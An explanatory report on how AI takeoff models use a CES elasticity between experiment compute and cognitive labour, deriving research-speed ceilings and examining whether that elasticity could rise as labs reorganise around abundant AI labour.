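# How AI takeoff models set the substitution between compute and cognitive labour, and whether they let it change over time

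## Background: two research inputs, one elasticity and a ceiling on speed

An AI takeoff model estimates how quickly AI would go from doing part of the work of research, or of the whole economy, to doing all of it or far surpassing the people who did it before. Most of these models take their equations from growth economics and centre on a feedback loop in which AI systems help with research that produces better AI systems, which then help more. Besides thinking, or cognitive labour, AI research needs computing power to test ideas, and this depends on chip factories and power stations that nobody can multiply in a month. Modellers must therefore decide how far more cognitive labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips. Most use a single number, the elasticity of substitution, and hold it constant throughout the takeoff.

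### What a takeoff model computes

"Takeoff speed" is, in practice, the time AI takes to get from one level of capability to another. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counted the years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. ("Readily" means that firms would profit from adapting their workflows and could do it within a year.) He calls the 20 per cent starting point fairly arbitrary, and others choose different start and end points, so two forecasts of a three-year takeoff may be predicting quite different things. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from an "Automated Coder", a system able to replace the entire coding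 staff of an AI company, to AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional.

Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed, both measured in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. His best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though he found anything from one to eight plausible. If human investment alone raised effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, covering that distance would take eight years. His fuller simulation, which includes more bottlenecks, gave about twelve years with no help from AI and about five when partial automation fed back into progress. How much time this feedback saves depends on how much research the extra AI labour can get done, which depends in turn on how well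 labour can substitute for compute.

In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of hardware because AI improves AI software, and better software yields more AI labour from the same chips. Definitions differ on how much acceleration is required. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, requires the growth rate of AI technology to keep rising as the technology improves, with compute and human staff both fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call roughly that condition "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets a practical threshold of at least five orders of magnitude of growth in effective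 training compute in under a year, on existing hardware. The case is artificial, since companies do keep buying chips, but it isolates how much additional labour can achieve without additional compute.

### Why AI research has two inputs

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes software progress to cognitive labour, which is used to design better algorithms, and experiment compute, which is used to test them. Cognitive labour (L) is thinking done by people or AI systems. Experiment compute (K) is the computing power used to try out research ideas, excluding what is used to train finished models or run them for users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, although other accounts split the total very differently.

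Modellers separate cognitive labour from experiment compute because a software explosion would increase the first but not the second. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write total research labour after automation as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that fit on the available inference compute (the chips that run finished models). If the software comes to need half as much compute per copy, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but there are no more chips for experiments. Some models leave experiments out. The only compute in Tadepalli's model is inference compute, and he warns that his results therefore do not cover a shortage of experiment compute.

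Whitfill and Wu give reasons why cognitive labour might or might not substitute well for experiments. With abundant labour, a lab could choose experiments more carefully, design them better and learn more from small ones, and so need fewer large runs. But an idea about how to train a large model must eventually be tested in a large, expensive run. Forethought describes a similar argument from sceptics, who say that machine learning is an empirical science in which nobody can work out from first principles which methods will succeed, and that past a certain point, adding AI researchers to code experiments makes no difference if all the chips are busy.

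The definition of K, the scarce input, also matters. If K means raw computing power, it is fixed by assumption. If it means the number of experiments at a given level of capability, it grows with software efficiency, because a more efficient algorithm lets each experiment use less compute. Whitfill and Wu consider a third possibility, the number of near-frontier experiments, each using a set fraction of the compute in the largest current training run. They divide a firm's research compute by its training compute and multiply by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs; if trials at a thousandth of full size are reliable, the factor is 1,000. Better algorithms increase effective research and training compute in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same and software progress does not increase the number of these experiments a firm can run.

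### The elasticity and the CES function

The elasticity of substitution (σ) is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that follows a one per cent change in their relative price. John Hicks introduced the idea in 1932, for labour and capital. Suppose researchers' salaries double relative to the price of compute, and a lab adjusts its mix of the two (own arithmetic throughout). At σ = 0.5, the lab raises its compute per researcher by 41 per cent, and salaries take up a larger share of its budget. At σ = 1, compute per researcher doubles and the salary share stays the same. At σ = 2, compute per researcher quadruples and the salary share falls. A low σ means the lab finds it hard to replace the input that has become more expensive.

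To get from this number to research output, modellers use the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought it into economics in 1961, a collaboration that *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) reconstructs from archives. For AI research it reads:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is the effective research input that compute and labour produce together, and α, between zero and one, is the weight on compute. The substitution parameter ρ carries the same information as σ in a form that suits the algebra:

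ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

An elasticity of 0.5 thus corresponds to ρ = −1, and an elasticity of 2 to ρ = 0.5. Doubling both inputs always doubles F, but ρ governs the result of increasing only one.

The inputs are perfect complements at one extreme, where σ = 0 and ρ approaches minus infinity. Output then equals the smaller input, F = min(K, L). Taxis and drivers on a single shift are close to this, since a firm with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver. When ρ is negative but finite, the inputs are ordinary complements. In a restaurant kitchen with four ovens, more cooks help by preparing the dishes better and wasting less oven time, but the ovens limit the number of roasts however many cooks there are.

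At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit as ρ approaches zero is the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^α · L^(1−α). On a farm with fixed land, this would mean that each 1 per cent increase in labour raises the harvest by the same percentage, however many people already work there. Each additional worker adds less than the one before, but the harvest can grow without limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for research in general and gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research and development spending in American data.

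When σ is above 1 and ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and either can produce output alone. For example, an electricity company that owns both gas and coal plants can generate power with either fuel. In AI research, this would mean that enough thinking could produce progress without any experiments.

If we measure both inputs in units that make today's quantities equal to one, the weight α is the percentage by which F rises when compute rises by one per cent from today's level. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a lab that minimises its costs, this percentage equals compute's share of spending. Forethought uses α = 0.5 throughout its note, as if a lab spent equal amounts on researchers and experiments, but it chose this value for convenience and did not measure it.

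### From research input to progress

A second equation, the idea-production law, connects research input to progress:

dS/dt = θ·S^φ·F^λ

S is the level of software, dS/dt is the rate at which it improves, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The economist Charles Jones proposed this form in 1995 for technology in general. The exponent φ determines whether ideas get harder to find. When φ is below one, a constant research effort produces a falling percentage growth rate, because researchers make the easy improvements first and each further one takes more effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of industries from farming to semiconductors estimate φ to be well below one. The exponent λ sets the penalty for working in parallel. When λ is below one, doubling the research input less than doubles the rate of progress, since some teams duplicate what others are doing. Whether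 a software explosion can occur depends on φ, λ and ρ together.

### The speed ceiling

Now fix compute at today's level, K = 1, and let labour grow without limit. The compute term αK^ρ stays at α. When ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by a positive power of L, so the labour term (1 − α)L^ρ shrinks towards zero. Only the compute term remains inside the brackets, and F approaches

α^(1/ρ)

This is the speed ceiling, the highest research pace reachable with fixed compute and unlimited cognitive labour. It is expressed as a multiple of today's pace, at which K and L both equal one and so F does too. The ceiling is finite for every ρ below zero. When ρ is zero or positive, the labour term does not vanish and there is no ceiling. The table below gives the values Forethought obtains with α = 0.5, and its σ column is calculated using the conversion above.

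| ρ | σ | Speed ceiling, as a multiple of today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | about 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | none |

The elasticities in the second column range only from 0.5 to 1, but the corresponding ceilings range from 2 to infinity. At the bottom of the table, a difference of 0.1 in ρ separates a thousandfold ceiling from no ceiling.

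One sceptical argument about software explosions relies on the figures in this table. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and wrote that complementarity this strong would make a software explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought, which disputes that conclusion, reconstructs the reasoning by rounding ρ to −0.4, which means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as it does now. In this reconstruction, diminishing returns would slow progress further as it neared that limit.

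The formula can also be used to calculate ρ from a guess about the ceiling. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, which rules out values of ρ below about −0.3, and has some doubt about a ceiling below 30, which corresponds to ρ below −0.2. It considers −0.2 to 0 the most likely range. This range is based on a judgement about what superhuman researchers could do with today's chips, informed by conversations with people in the field, and the algebra is not further evidence for it.

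The figures in the table also depend on assumptions about α and λ. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if compute has a weight (α) of 0.5, about 6 if the weight is 0.7, and about 410 if it is 0.3 (own arithmetic). The height of the ceiling is therefore very sensitive to α, though Forethought describes α as less important for its purposes than ρ. Forethought also reads F directly as the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, the pace depends on the square root of F, and a ceiling of 32 falls to about 5.7 (own arithmetic).

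### A thousandfold rise in labour

Labour will not be infinite, so the speedup from a finite increase also matters. Suppose compute is fixed, α is 0.5 and λ is 1, and automation multiplies cognitive labour by a thousand. At ρ = −0.2, L^ρ is 1000^(−0.2), or about 0.25. The average of 1 and 0.25 is about 0.63, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives 10.4, so research becomes about ten times as fast. The following table repeats the calculation for other values. All these figures are this report's own arithmetic, intended as an illustration and not a forecast.

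| ρ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 65.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | none |

At ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour achieves most of the gain that more labour can ever bring, and a further factor of 100 adds little. At ρ = −0.1, the same thousandfold increase reaches less than 2 per cent of the ceiling. Early in a takeoff, the slow climb towards the limit of 1,024 therefore matters much more than the limit itself.

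Forethought concludes from a similar comparison that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes no big difference while labour is one to three orders of magnitude above the human contribution, but a large difference from about five orders of magnitude. The table supports the second claim but only part of the first. At ten times the labour, the two values give nearly the same result, but at a thousand times they differ by a factor of three (10.4 against 31.6). A threefold difference in research pace could separate a one-year takeoff from a three-year one.

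Economists often estimate ρ, as Forethought points out, in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by no more than about a factor of two. Over that range, as the first column shows, the four values of ρ imply almost identical output. Someone who saw only how much production rose when labour doubled would have to measure output to within about 2 per cent to tell a ρ of −0.4 from 0. (Economists generally look at how firms respond to prices, which distinguishes the values better.) A takeoff forecast then applies the estimate to increases of a thousandfold or more, where the same values imply very different output. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, so even a precise estimate from ordinary conditions would not show whether the curve keeps its shape at that scale.

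All these figures also assume that σ stays the same over time. The CES function does not require this, because the "constant" in its name means only that σ does not vary with the mix of inputs. Yet nearly everyone who uses the function in a takeoff model fixes ρ once. A lab that received a thousand times its present research labour next month would at first have to use it with methods designed for scarce researchers. Forethought suggests that ρ might be well below zero at that point and close to zero after the lab had reorganised its work. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's model, expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts, partly because the model leaves out any shift towards research that needs less compute. In the thousandfold example, a move from ρ = −0.4 to ρ = 0 would raise the pace of research from about five times today's to more than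 thirty times, with no new chips or researchers.

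## Why substitution may be easier in the long run than in the short run

The idea that reorganisation can raise a low elasticity comes from Charles Jones, who also proposed the idea-production law. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, tried to reconcile facts about economic growth that seemed to contradict each other. Growth in American income per head had shown no trend for 125 years, while computers, turbines and other equipment kept getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. According to a standard theorem, growth can be steady only if all technical progress works as if it added workers, or if σ between capital and labour equals one. Falling equipment prices look like progress in capital, which leaves σ = 1. But most estimates of σ were below one, and capital's share of national income, which σ = 1 would hold constant, moved a good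 deal. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain it rose from about 32 to about 40 per cent between the early 1980s and the 1990s.

Jones suggested that the estimates of σ and the movements in shares reflect the short run, while steady growth depends only on the long run. All three are consistent if σ is below one over a few years and equal to one over decades.

### Choosing among techniques

Jones treats a production technique as an idea, a recipe for combining inputs in particular proportions. A technique works well with the mix of inputs it was designed for and badly with any other. For example, a kitchen that serves roasts from four ovens gains little from a fortieth cook, but if it switches to dishes that need a lot of chopping and little baking, it can feed many more people with the same ovens. In the short run, substitution is limited to what one recipe allows, while in the long run it also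 depends on which other recipes people can find.

In the simplest version, each technique allows no substitution at all:

Y = min(aK, bL)

Applied to AI research, Y is the pace of research, a is how much of it the technique gets from each unit of compute, and b is how much it gets from each unit of cognitive labour. Suppose a lab can use any technique on the frontier

a^α · b^(1−α) = N

where N stands for the state of knowledge about research methods. To get more from each unit of compute, the lab must accept less from each researcher.

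Whatever amounts of K and L it has, the lab does best when aK = bL. If aK were larger, some compute would sit idle, and the lab would gain by moving to a technique with a lower a and a higher b. If bL were larger, researchers would sit idle and the lab would gain by moving the other way. At the best choice both terms equal Y, so a = Y/K and b = Y/L. Putting these into the frontier gives (Y/K)^α · (Y/L)^(1−α) = N, and because the exponents add up to one, this simplifies to

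Y = N · K^α · L^(1−α)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, with σ = 1. Each technique has a σ of zero, so all the substitution comes from switching between techniques.

As a worked example (own arithmetic), let K, L and N all start at one, with α = 0.5, and let cognitive labour rise a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. If the lab keeps its old technique, research doesn't speed up, because the smaller of 1 and 1,000 is still 1. If it switches to the best technique for the new mix, research becomes 31.6 times as fast. But that technique must get 31.6 times as much progress out of each chip as the old one did, while each researcher contributes about a thirtieth as much as before. With 100,000 times the labour, each chip must yield 316 times as much progress.

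With compute fixed at one, the pace of research equals a. Claiming that research has no speed limit therefore means claiming that a has no upper limit, so that some method can get any given amount of research out of a chip if enough thinking goes in. Suppose instead that the most compute-efficient method anyone can devise gets ten times as much from a chip as today's methods do. Research then speeds up along the Cobb-Douglas curve until labour reaches 100 times its present level, after which extra labour adds nothing (own arithmetic). If the best method gets 100 times as much from a chip, the curve goes flat at 10,000 times the present labour. The number of techniques suited to labs with plenty of chips and few people doesn't affect this limit.

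### Whether the menu runs out

The smooth frontier above simplifies Jones's own version, in which techniques turn up at random, each with its own productivity for each of the two inputs. He proves that if these productivities come from independent Pareto distributions, the best techniques found so far trace out a Cobb-Douglas function as the number of draws grows. In a simulation with 300 techniques, 1 per cent more capital per worker raised output per worker by 0.336 per cent, close to the theoretical third of a per cent. He then simulated an economy that discovered nearly a million techniques over 100 years and used the best one each year. Even though each technique had a σ of 0.5, output per worker grew steadily on average, by 1.92 per cent a year against a theoretical 2 per cent.

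The Pareto assumption matters because it means there are always better techniques left to find. Jones explains it with heights and incomes. If you sample people at random, the chance that a new tallest person beats the old record by more than 5 per cent shrinks as the record rises, since nobody is ten feet tall. With incomes, the chance stays the same however high the record is. Long-run Cobb-Douglas requires techniques to be distributed like incomes. Jones's main reason for thinking they are is the economist Samuel Kortum's result that growth driven by a search for ideas can stay steady only if the ideas have this kind of tail. That inference is reasonable for a whole economy over a century, but it gives much less reason to expect an endless supply of ways to save compute in machine learning.

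Jones admits in the draft that a long-run elasticity of exactly one is "somewhat arbitrary" without an explanation, and he uses the Pareto distribution to explain it. The published version, *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2005), keeps the Pareto assumption and the result. But Growiec (2008), in *A New Class of Production Functions and an Argument against Purely Labor-Augmenting Technical Change*, found that modifying Jones's assumptions "even very slightly" overturns the result. For example, if the two numbers on each ball are correlated, the long-run function belongs to a wider class that includes Cobb-Douglas and CES as special cases.

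This matters more for takeoff models than for most of economics, because the ceiling disappears only when σ reaches one. With α = 0.5, a long-run σ of 0.8 implies a ceiling of 16 times today's pace, and a σ of 0.9 implies a ceiling of 512 times (own arithmetic). An economist explaining factor shares could treat 0.9 as close enough to one, but a modeller who multiplies labour by a million cannot.

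### What economists have estimated

Almost as a matter of logic, σ is at least as high in the long run as in the short run, because a firm that is free to change its technique can also keep the old one. *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2019) models firms that pay a cost to move along a known frontier, for example by replacing telephone customer support with a website. σ takes its short-run value before any firm has moved, and it is always higher once all have finished moving, provided that they don't settle at an end of the frontier. How much higher depends on the frontier's curvature. If the frontier is a straight line in logarithms, as in the derivation above, the long-run σ is one. Other shapes give other values, including some above one.

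León-Ledesma and Satchi also built this mechanism into a model of the American economy, with a short-run σ below one and a long-run σ of one. The model matched the short-run and medium-run movements of labour's share of income well, which supports a gap between short-run and long-run σ. The fit is weaker evidence that long-run σ is one, because they chose that value to make the model compatible with steady growth and did not estimate it.

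The best-known direct measurement in the takeoff debate comes from a 2014 working paper by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which is the source of Epoch AI's figure of 0.7. The published version, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, which puts Epoch AI's figure at the top of the range.

Oberfield and Raval started from individual plants in the US Census of Manufactures and compared those in places with high and low wages. A high local wage might itself result from the technology that local plants use, so they isolated the part of the wage differences that came from other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. Within plants, they found a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The figure for the whole sector is higher because of competition between plants. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines see their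 costs go up less than others do, so they can undercut the others and win customers. The sector as a whole then uses more capital per worker, even if no plant has changed its methods. In the simplest case:

σ(sector) = (1 − χ)·σ(plant) + χ·ε

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how readily customers switch between plants' products, and χ measures, from zero to one, how much plants differ in their use of capital. If a plant's σ is 0.4, ε is 4 and χ is 0.05, the sector's σ is 0.58 (own calculation). About a third of this comes from customers switching, the same share that Oberfield and Raval report.

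This part of the calculation uses the plants and techniques that exist in a given year, so the gap between the plant and sector elasticities isn't an effect of time. The gap does have a counterpart in AI research. Forethought argues that there are several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing experiments better, or building better software around existing models, and that labs will shift towards whichever route compute constrains least. Oberfield and Raval's formula suggests that this shift will make it much easier to substitute labour for compute only if the routes differ a lot in how much compute they need and progress on one is a good replacement for progress on another. If a better model needs advances on all of them, moving researchers to the routes that need less compute helps much less.

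When Oberfield and Raval let the technological frontier shift in response to prices, σ ends up somewhere between their baseline estimate and one. This agrees with Jones about the direction of the effect but doesn't settle its size. Oberfield and Raval also found that the sector's σ fell slightly between 1972 and 2007. This doesn't contradict Jones's hypothesis, which does not predict a rise, because a measurement in any given year reflects that year's techniques, and these may be as inflexible as those of earlier years.

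Other estimates vary widely. Oberfield and Raval list values of 0.84 for the American economy as a whole, 1.25 from differences between countries in the price of capital, and 1.3 to 1.6 from Thomas Piketty's work on inequality. The estimates vary because a fall in labour's share of income has two possible explanations. Firms may have substituted machines for expensive workers, or new technology may have favoured machines at any wage, and data on outputs, inputs and prices over time cannot separate the two without further assumptions. This problem probably explains some of the estimates near one. Jones cites work by Pol Antràs showing that they typically come from studies that ignore technological change, and that ignoring it pushes the estimate towards one.

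Studies that address these problems have not found a σ near one. Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, filtered short-lived fluctuations out of data on American industries, leaving only the slow movements, and got a σ of about 0.4. They got lower values with methods that leave the fluctuations in. So σ rose with the time horizon, as Jones would expect, but was still less than half of what he needs. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected more than 3,000 published estimates with an average of 0.9. After correcting for journals' preference for certain results and for two weaknesses of method, they got about 0.3.

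### Growth with and without more capital

If the direct estimates are this low, the case for a long-run σ of one depends mostly on the growth record. Forethought also relies on this record when it describes Cobb-Douglas as a good model of long-run growth. But the capital stock grew along with everything else over the period it covers.

Suppose σ is permanently 0.5, with α = 0.5, and technical progress lets each worker do the work of ten. If firms also build ten times as much capital, output rises tenfold and capital's share of income stays at 50 per cent. Anyone looking only at the shares would conclude that σ is one. If capital stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 1.8 and capital's share rises to 91 per cent (own arithmetic). Steady shares in the past are therefore compatible with a severe bottleneck in a software intelligence explosion, where hardware is fixed by definition.

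In the other case that the growth theorem permits, all progress works as if it added workers. Jones in his draft, and León-Ledesma and Satchi after him, think this an unlikely account of history, because nobody has a convincing reason why progress should take only that form and the falling price of equipment suggests that it has not. These are fair objections, but they mean that the growth record supports a long-run σ of one only because the alternative seems unlikely.

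The historical evidence also comes from the wrong case, because industrial economies have kept adding capital per worker and so needed techniques that use more of it. In Jones's century-long simulation, output per worker multiplies, but output per unit of capital shows no upward trend in the techniques that firms choose. Fixed compute with abundant cognitive labour requires the opposite. Compute per unit of cognitive labour falls by a factor of a thousand or more, and the whole gain has to come from getting more out of each chip. Even if an economy never runs out of ways to use more capital per worker, it could quickly run out of ways to use less.

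### Could AI researchers reorganise in days?

Forethought applies Jones's hypothesis when it suggests that ρ would rise towards zero once a lab had reorganised around abundant AI labour. In manufacturing, such a change takes years or decades. AI researchers who think much faster than people might make it in days or weeks, so ρ might look close to zero to an outside observer almost from the start.

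How plausible this is depends partly on what keeps substitution low in the short run. In one family of models that Jones discusses, a machine needs a certain crew once built, so the economy can change its mix of inputs only as it replaces old machines with new ones. AI research looks more flexible than a factory in this respect, because a lab can take the chips running one large experiment today and use them to run a thousand small ones tomorrow. If chips were as inflexible as the machines in those models, a lab with a fixed stock of hardware couldn't make this adjustment.

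It is harder to know what to do with the chips instead. León-Ledesma and Satchi assume that firms already know the frontier and only have to pay for the move. In Jones's model, techniques have to be discovered, but their number grows at a rate set outside the model, so scarce capital never slows discovery. Fast thinkers could plausibly switch to known techniques in weeks, for example by planning experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early, rewriting inefficient code and reanalysing old results. But the search for new research methods that get around the compute bottleneck is itself limited by compute. Researchers have to train large models to find out whether a trick that works in small models also works in large ones, and they have to check a new rule for extrapolating from small runs against large runs before they can trust it.

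A rough calculation illustrates how much this could matter (own arithmetic). Suppose today's lab would need two years of research to discover the new methods. With a thousand times the labour and a ρ of −0.4, the old methods allow about five times today's pace, so the discovery would take about five months, or somewhat less if early findings speed up later ones. Finishing in two weeks would require 52 times today's pace, which is nine times the lab's short-run ceiling. If the new methods needed only ten weeks of research at today's pace, two weeks would be enough. "Days or weeks" is therefore believable if most of the work is thinking, or if the new methods are close to existing ones. It is much less believable for the large changes in method that a thousandfold or greater rise in labour would eventually require.

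Forethought also makes a more radical argument that there will always be more ways to substitute cognitive labour for compute, using a toy example it credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With unlimited AI researchers, some could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and so carry out experiments without any experiment compute. The example shows that there is no strict ceiling on substitution in the limit, but it has little bearing on a real lab, as Forethought accepts. AI researchers also run on chips, and a chip does far less of this arithmetic when it runs an AI working "in its head" than when it runs the experiment directly.

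The last decade provides more useful evidence. Forethought points out that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments. Algorithmic progress did not slow, which suggests that researchers adapted in the way Jones describes, by learning to rely on smaller experiments. But the number of researchers and the total amount of compute both rose over the same years, so we can't infer from this period how far researchers would adapt if compute stood still.

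Forethought also objects that factory data measure the effect of additional workers, not of smarter or faster ones. It cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the objection is sound. In the model of techniques above, a larger workforce moves the lab along the frontier, while a more talented one could also raise N by inventing new methods. Greater talent might therefore raise a ceiling that adding workers could not.

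Forethought criticises the low estimates of σ because the factory data behind them cover only a narrow range of input ratios. But if small changes in the input ratio can't show that σ would be 0.5 over a thousandfold change, they can't show that it would be one either. Despite its argument about fast reorganisation, Forethought thinks the ρ of zero in its earlier work was probably a bit too high.

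Another assumption of the argument is that all the researchers arrive at once, whereas labs are more likely to automate research step by step. That would give them time to adapt, and by the time labour had grown a hundredfold they might already be using methods suited to fifty times the original amount. But the best method keeps changing as long as labour keeps growing. If AI labour doubled every month and a change of methods took six months, a lab would have 64 times as much labour when each new method was ready as when it began work on it (own arithmetic). The lab's elasticity would then stay between its short-run and long-run values throughout the takeoff, which a model with a single fixed ρ cannot represent.

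## How a rising elasticity can be written into a model

The most direct way to let substitution get easier during a takeoff is to give ρ a timetable:

ρ(t) = ρ_long + (ρ_short − ρ_long)·e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the lab began to reorganise, ρ_short describes substitution with the old methods, and ρ_long describes it once the lab has finished changing them. The adjustment time τ sets how quickly substitution moves from the first value to the second. After one τ, 63 per cent of the gap has closed, and after two, 86 per cent. A modeller now has to estimate three numbers instead of one and choose a start date.

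The start date is hard to choose because labs that automate step by step have no single day when reorganisation begins. The date would be clear if a million AI researchers arrived at once. The formula also raises ρ over time whether or not labour grows, so substitution gets easier every year even in a lab whose staff and chips never change and which has no reason to reorganise.

In the limit, only ρ_long matters. If it is below zero, the speed ceiling settles at the corresponding finite value. If it is zero, the ceiling is finite at every date but rises extremely fast. Starting from ρ = −0.4, with α = 0.5, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 111 after one τ and about 364,000 after two (own arithmetic). Setting ρ_long to zero therefore effectively removes the compute bottleneck from about 2τ onwards.

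The ceiling also depends on whether σ or ρ follows the curve. After one τ, it is 111 if ρ closes its gap at this rate and 366 if σ does (own arithmetic). Jones's argument for easier substitution in the long run gives no reason to prefer either version.

### Why the function needs a baseline

Changing ρ partway through a simulation can raise research output even when the inputs stay the same, and the size of the rise depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and 1,000 researchers, and a modeller puts these numbers directly into the CES function with α = 0.5. Raising ρ from −0.4 to 0 increases output from 3,916 units of research to 10,000, making research 2.6 times as fast. If the modeller counts chips in thousands, the same change in ρ raises output by only 29 per cent. If chips are counted in hundreds, so that both inputs equal 1,000, the change has no effect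 (own arithmetic throughout).

Economists avoid this by "normalising" the function, a method that Olivier de La Grandville introduced in 1989. They measure everything relative to a baseline point:

F/F₀ = [α(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K₀, L₀ and F₀ are the compute, labour and research pace at the baseline. The units cancel. For any ρ, the curve passes through the baseline with the same slope, which α sets, so changing ρ alters the curve only away from the baseline. Klump, McAdam and Willman survey the method in *The normalized CES production function* and present it as a promising answer to uncertainties that had long held back the use of functions with σ different from one. Growiec and Muck (2019) point out in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions* that the Cobb-Douglas function doesn't need it, because a change of units there only multiplies output by a constant.

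After normalising, the results no longer depend on the choice of units, but they still depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose labour has risen a hundredfold and ρ then moves from −0.4 to 0. If the baseline is the original mix of inputs, the pace of research rises from 3.9 to 10 times its starting level. If the baseline is the new mix, the pace stays at 3.9 times, and the higher ρ makes a difference only as more labour is added. A further hundredfold rise in labour would bring the pace to 100 times its starting level with the first baseline and 7.4 times with the second (own arithmetic).

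The original mix is the better baseline if today's methods suit today's inputs. Reorganising now would then gain nothing, as that baseline implies, and gains would appear as the mix moves away from the one the methods were built for. But if labs still use methods from a time when researchers were scarcer relative to compute, the baseline should be a past mix, and reorganising would bring an immediate gain.

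### What sets the adjustment time

Consider a lab with fixed compute and α = 0.5, whose cognitive labour grows at a steady rate from 1 to 100 over one year. Reorganisation starts at the beginning of the year and moves ρ from −0.4 towards 0, with today's mix as the baseline. If ρ never moves, research at the end of the year is 3.9 times as fast as at the start. With a τ of three years it is 4.9 times as fast, and with a τ of one month 10 times. (All the figures in this subsection are own arithmetic.)

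These cases fix τ in calendar time, which suits changes that depend on people and institutions, such as signing contracts or retraining staff. If AI systems do the reorganising, τ should shrink as there are more of them. To allow for this, a modeller can replace the timetable with a rule for the speed of change:

dρ/dt = (ρ_long − ρ)/τ

With a constant τ, this gives the same path as before. But τ can now depend on another variable in the model. If τ is inversely proportional to AI labour, it falls from three years at the start of the year to 11 days by the end.

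Alternatively, the lab may need experiments to find out which new methods work. If the number of useful experiments depends on compute, and compute is fixed, τ stays at three years however many AI researchers the lab has, and the result is the same as with calendar time. In an intermediate case, reorganisation speeds up at the same rate as research as a whole, so extra labour helps but is limited by the same bottleneck.

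| What sets the speed of reorganisation | ρ after one year | Research pace, as a multiple of the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps its old methods | −0.40 | 3.9 |
| Calendar time, τ = 3 years | −0.29 | 4.9 |
| A fixed number of experiments, τ = 3 years | −0.29 | 4.9 |
| The pace of research, τ = 3 years at first | −0.15 | 6.8 |
| The amount of AI labour, τ = 3 years at first | about 0 | 10.0 |
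| Calendar time, τ = 1 month | about 0 | 10.0 |

Four of these rows start from the same τ of three years, but the final pace differs by a factor of two depending on what the lab needs in order to reorganise. Forethought's suggestion that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks corresponds to the row in which τ shrinks with AI labour. A sceptic who accepts the same starting value and the same long-run ρ of zero, but thinks reorganisation needs experiments, can still expect research to go only five times as fast after a year.

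The difference over the whole year is smaller than the difference at the end, because labour is far below a hundred times its starting level for most of the year. With its old methods, the lab does as much research in the year as it would have done in about 2.4 years at the starting pace. With instant reorganisation, the figure is about 3.9 years.

### An elasticity that depends on the mix

Another option leaves time out and makes σ depend on the ratio of the two inputs. Economists proposed many such "variable elasticity" functions around 1970. Growiec and Muck bring several of them into one family, and in one branch of it the elasticity is

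σ = 1 + (σ₀ − 1)·(k/k₀)^ψ

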